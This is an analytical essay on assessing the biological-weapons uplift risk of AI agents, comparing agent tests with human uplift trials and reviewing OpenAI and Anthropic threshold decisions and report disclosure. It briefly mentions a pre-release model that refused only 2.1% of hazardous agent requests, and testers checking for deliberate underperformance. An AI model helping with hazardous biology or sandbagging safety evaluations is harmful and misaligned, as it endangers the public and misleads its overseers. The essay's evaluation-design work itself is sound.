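### When an agent gets a person's budget

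Agent runs are cheap partly because testers give agents small budgets. The next table shows what a run would cost if its budget matched the cost of a person's time at $200 an hour. The last column gives the total cost of the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% success rate.

| Budget for each run | One run | 10 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens | $50 | $500 | $15,000 |
| 2.5 hours of a person's time | $500 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
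| 16 hours | $3,200 | $32,000 | $957,000 |
| 15 eight-hour working days | $24,000 | $240,000 | $7.2 million |

Testing an agent with an equal budget is still cheap on a short task. In the earlier example, raising the budget for each attempt from $50 to $500 would increase the cost per model-month from $6,800 to about $19,000, a small fraction of the trial's cost. On tasks that take a person weeks, ten runs are affordable, but doing enough runs to rule out a rare success could cost several times as much as Active Site's entire trial.

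These figures are upper limits, since an agent may finish or get stuck long before spending $24,000. Equal spending is a better rule for comparing a model with people than for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker will keep spending as long as it helps. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic could raise the budget, justify the current one or show how scores change with more computing. The last option is inexpensive for the RNA task, where eight runs at each of four budgets ($50, $100, $200 and $400) would cost $6,000 in total.

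Dollar budgets also go out of date. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, a fifth less than the price the reviewers used ten weeks earlier, so $500 now buys 12.5 million output tokens instead of 10 million. Testers should report an agent's score with its limits in tokens and hours as well as dollars, so others can repeat the test after prices change.

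## Choosing a design for an agentic system and acting on the result

An assessor who must evaluate a new agent before a release date can rarely run both a full human uplift trial and a full autonomous agent evaluation. Five questions help the assessor decide which to run first and what its result can justify. Most of the answers depend on the safety policy, the task and the release plan, so the assessor can work them out before the model is finished.

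1. Does the threshold refer to a human user? If it concerns only what the model does alone, the assessor needs an autonomous evaluation. If it concerns help to people, only a trial can measure that help, and the trial needs an arm whose members can hand work to the agent.
2. Is the whole task digital? If it is, an agent test can cover the full chain and a trial may take only days. If part of the task is physical, the assessor should test the agent on the digital steps and start preparing a laboratory trial at the same time.
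3. Does the agent alone match people who use it? If it does, agent runs can stand in for the digital part of a trial for the next model or two. If assisted people do clearly better, agent runs understate the risk. If the agent does better, the assessor should check whether the participants were free to delegate.
4. Can the developer reverse the release? A company that hosts its model can release it with strong safeguards while a trial continues. A company that lets people download the model can't take it back, so it should finish the trial first or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.
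5. How long until the next model? If the next model will arrive before a trial reports, the agent test has to guide the release, and the trial's main use is to check whether that test can be trusted.

The first two answers determine where to start.

| | Whole task digital | Part of the task physical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold about people the model helps | Agent test, then a short trial at a computer | Agent test of the digital steps, while preparing a laboratory trial |
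| Threshold about the model acting alone | Agent test of the whole chain | Agent test in a simulated or automated laboratory |

Assessors should usually run an agent test first because it is quick, but it can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold only when the threshold concerns what the model can do on its own. If the threshold concerns how much the model helps people, and the previous model already passed the available agent tests, another pass would add almost no information, and the assessor should go straight to a human uplift trial.

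| Result | What it justifies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores high on a digital step that holds people back | Stronger safeguards now, and a trial | Whether people succeed more often |
| Agent scores low with good tools and a large budget | Ruling out a threshold about the model alone, if the failed step is necessary | Whether the agent helps someone who can do that step |
| Trial finds a large uplift | Treating the threshold as crossed | How much of the help safeguards would block |
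| Trial finds no uplift, with a narrow interval | Lighter safeguards for this model | The next model, and users unlike the participants |
| Trial finds no uplift, with a wide interval | A larger trial or an easier task | Whether there is a modest uplift |

### Why an agent's score cannot settle uplift

Suppose a project has five independent steps. An agent does four of them correctly 95% of the time each but always fails the fifth, so working alone it never completes the project and scores zero. A technician succeeds at the fifth step 90% of the time but at each of the others only 20% of the time. Without the agent, the technician completes the project about once in 700 attempts. If the agent does its four steps and the technician does the fifth, they succeed 73% of the time.

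A high score can overstate how much an agent helps. Suppose an agent writes a correct plan every time, but people with internet access already do so 80% of the time, and only one correct plan in ten works in the lab. The agent then raises overall success from 8% to 10%.

A low score is more useful if the assessor records where the agent stopped and asks who could do that step. The score is fairly reassuring about everyone else if only a handful of specialists could do it, but hardly reassuring if any laboratory technician could.

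### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's July 2025 decision about ChatGPT agent is a good test of the procedure. The threshold concerned novices, part of the task was physical, and OpenAI hosted the model. In such a case, the procedure is to test the agent on the digital steps, strengthen safeguards if the scores are high, and run a trial with an agent-assisted arm.

OpenAI did the first two. Besides question sets, it used SecureBio's agent tests, in which the agent got a perfect score on a DNA design task in nearly every run. It also invited seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. On average, they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. Its results were weaker on agentic tasks, perhaps because of technical glitches. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers moving between fields. An undergraduate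 would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and some of the agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

This evidence did not establish novice uplift, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the High level, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. That is a sensible reason for precaution, because gradual progress might never trigger a rule that requires one model to be dramatically better than the last. Active Site's trial later found no significant effect from AI assistance, but it had no separate arm for people delegating to an agent, so it doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

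The classification has since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* applied the High level to the main reasoning model "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* applied it to all three models in that family. Once a developer treats every flagship model as High, another test of how much a model helps novices is unlikely to change its decision unless the result could justify relaxing the safeguards. Tests for the Critical level and tests of the safeguards then matter more.

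OpenAI relied on question sets, prediction tasks and agent tests by outside evaluators to assess GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities. None of these compares experts who have the model with experts who don't, although one way a model can qualify as Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a new threat.

After an incident during testing, OpenAI determined that Astra's cybersecurity abilities might reach the Critical level, and it tightened controls before releasing the model. It encrypted saved copies, restricted early use by its own staff and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. An agent that can cause harm by itself may do so inside the company, so an assessor should ask, before internal use begins and again before release, what can be reversed.

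In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests used for the High level from those used for Critical, which makes it easier to see which level each result was meant to assess.

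One of the new tests, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), is close to what the procedure recommends for a model working alone on a partly physical task. Sequitur Research asked Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to check the results, work that would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. Astra had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes without human guidance after the start. But OpenAI had not yet set a level of performance that would count as concerning, so no score could have decided anything. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most people don't have.

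OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to seek dangerous ideas from a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, and found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This gives some reassurance about misuse by non-specialists, but less about misuse by experts, who would give the model better ideas and keep pushing after a poor answer.

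The quick outside tests led to a change before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes knowledge questions, agent tasks, a refusal test and manual probing by virologists. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous agent task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. An eight-week trial would have been too slow to find the problem in time, and a trial of any length would have missed it if it used a version without refusals.

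### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic faced a harder case in June 2026. Its crop exercise suggested that Claude Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce specialists. The company concluded that the model fell short, but still restricted access to the model's help with dual-use biology, research that could be used for good or harm. The developer of a hosted model can restrict the abilities in doubt without withdrawing the whole product.

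For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the automated test results and the experts' assessments supported different conclusions. On both automated tests for CB-2, the model produced results that Anthropic had defined in advance as notable. One test was the RNA design task. In the other, the model had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, and by reasoning alone it outperformed a specialist program used in a simple way.

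The experts were less impressed. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Reviewers criticised the model's weak ideas and poor judgement, and found that it sometimes misreported the findings of published studies and wrote plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. Anthropic called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

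The conclusion is reasonable, since a model with those weaknesses would be a poor substitute for a leading specialist. However, following the procedure would require a trial comparing teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist, and expert ratings only partly replace such a trial. The evidence is also weaker because the experts used a helpful-only version that Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the released model. Anthropic also found that better prompts and harnesses partly corrected the failures, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. An outside team with a better harness could therefore bring the model closer to the threshold without waiting for a new one.

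Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 and applied the same expanded safeguards. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the same kinds of evidence. Reusing a conclusion saves work when models are similar, but a long series of modest differences can add up, which is the problem OpenAI raised about ChatGPT agent. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal that drift.

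For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic again used a team exercise with people. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

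Without a threshold set in advance, a reader cannot tell whether the near doubling in estimated time saved was almost enough to change the decision or irrelevant to it.

### Regular trials, more automated tests or earlier precaution

METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, alongside the faster tests that developers run on every model. The trials would show whether the faster tests predict what people can do. AI companies could pool funding for the trials, or government institutes could run them. METR also suggests piloting trials with expert teams now, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and their tasks are harder to design.

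The main difficulty is delay. If a trial starts every six months and each takes eight months to report, as Active Site's did from its first laboratory session, the newest published result describes models that entered a trial 8 to 14 months earlier. Reporting in four months would reduce that to between 4 and 10 months. METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as models come out. This would shorten the delay further, but the organisers would need enough participants per model to measure each one separately.

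METR limits its proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them, although it cannot take back plans that people have already obtained. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This argument fails if people can download the model, if the possible harm is too great to accept even briefly, or if the next trial is too far away.

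Fable's brief withdrawal shows that a hosted release can be reversed quickly, but also that the decision can be poorly prepared. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, so the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions, and public access returned. Officials had raised concerns about the safeguards in informal talks, and SecureBio fears that the response to a model with dangerous biological abilities would be similarly improvised. Regular trials would help only if governments and developers had agreed beforehand how to act on the results.

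*Review of the CB risk determination* calls for more effort on automated tests, including new ones aimed at the obstacles that stop people from making weapons. Developers use powerful models internally before release, which leaves even less time for a trial. Anthropic objects that automated tests are carefully selected to bring out particular abilities, can miss general improvements that make research more productive, and don't capture the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory.

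The Mythos 5.1 decision suggests that adding more automated tests would not be enough. The model had already exceeded the notable level on both automated CB-2 tests, but Anthropic gave more weight to the experts' findings. A third test would have changed the decision only if Anthropic had agreed in advance to give it more weight. Automated tests are more valuable when the threshold concerns the model alone, or when a trial has shown that their scores correlate with human success.

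METR distinguishes the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to rely on them. One argument for acting before uplift is proven is that safeguards take time to build. Classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to find uplift would have no safeguards ready. Using safeguards early also lets a company find and correct their mistakes, such as blocking harmless scientific questions.

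A simple calculation shows when a developer should use them. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, H the expected monthly harm if it has and lacks strong safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and K their monthly cost in lost legitimate use. The safeguards are worthwhile when

p × e × H > K

If H is 20 times K and the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, they are worthwhile when p is above about 6%, which is far short of proof. Nobody knows H accurately, but for catastrophic weapons it may be large enough to justify acting on a small probability.

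Better safeguards lower that figure further. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. If such a change reduced K by 85% without making the safeguards less effective, the break-even probability in the example would fall from about 6% to about 1%. Researchers would also have less reason to object to precaution, which would make it easier to sustain.

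Precaution also has a weakness, because outsiders cannot easily predict or check it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that current thresholds are biased towards a finding of "not crossed". Nobody can ethically test the whole route to a weapon, so a developer can always point to a step that hasn't been tested. The paper proposes warning levels based on measurable progress, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much human correction the model needs. Developers would commit in advance to stronger safeguards at each level.

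This would answer Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2. A developer could announce, for example, that an estimated saving of 20 working days on a fixed task would trigger stronger safeguards. The level would still be partly arbitrary, and a poor measure could trigger expensive safeguards for a harmless model. Graders' estimates of time saved are an especially uncertain basis for a fixed rule. More error is acceptable in a warning level than in a final threshold, though, if the response to the warning is a larger trial or a temporary restriction.

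The three approaches suit different decisions, and the main resource they share is experts' limited time. A developer whose hosted agent changes every few weeks should set the initial safeguards by precaution, use agent tests to decide whether to tighten them, and run regular trials to check whether the agent tests are good enough to guide that decision. A developer planning to release downloadable weights should have trial evidence first, because it will have much less opportunity to learn afterwards.

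### What a report must disclose

An outsider can judge a result only if the report gives enough detail to separate the model's ability from the conditions of the test. A report of either design should state:

- The threshold in question, the result that would have changed the decision, and when the developer chose that result.
- The exact model version, which safeguards were active, and how the scores treat refusals. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio specifies the different configurations it tested and warns that its main scores exclude refused answers.
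- The dates of access, testing and release, and any changes to the model in between.
- The reason for believing that success at the proxy task predicts success at the dangerous one.
- The marking scheme, the definition of a critical failure, and whether graders knew who or what had produced the work.
- Every planned result, with its uncertainty, including results that did not support the conclusion.
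- Who paid for the test, who chose the methods and who could edit the report. METR gives a good example for Mythos 5.2: it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

A report of a human trial should also state:

- How many people the organisers recruited, assigned to each arm and lost, with their training and their experience of AI.
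- What the control arm could use, including any AI built into search engines, and how many participants broke the rules.
- How long participants worked, what instruction they received, and whether they could delegate whole tasks to an agent.
- The registered analysis, later changes to it, and success at each step as well as overall.

A report of an agent test should also state:

- The harness, the tools and the budget in tokens and hours, with the number of runs that reached a limit.
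- The number of runs on each task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
- Any help from people, including error messages they passed back or files they corrected.
- The conditions for the human baseline, and how the testers checked for invented results, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

Established standards cover many of these points. SecureBio, for instance, reviews its GPT-6.2 assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations.

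Details that would help an attacker, such as the dangerous tasks and the model's best answers, should stay private. *Review of the CB risk determination* suggests giving an outside assessor all the non-public evidence behind a decision, and answers to follow-up questions, so that the assessor can publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. The public report should then cover what the assessor saw, what the developer withheld from the assessor, and whether the assessor agreed with the decision.
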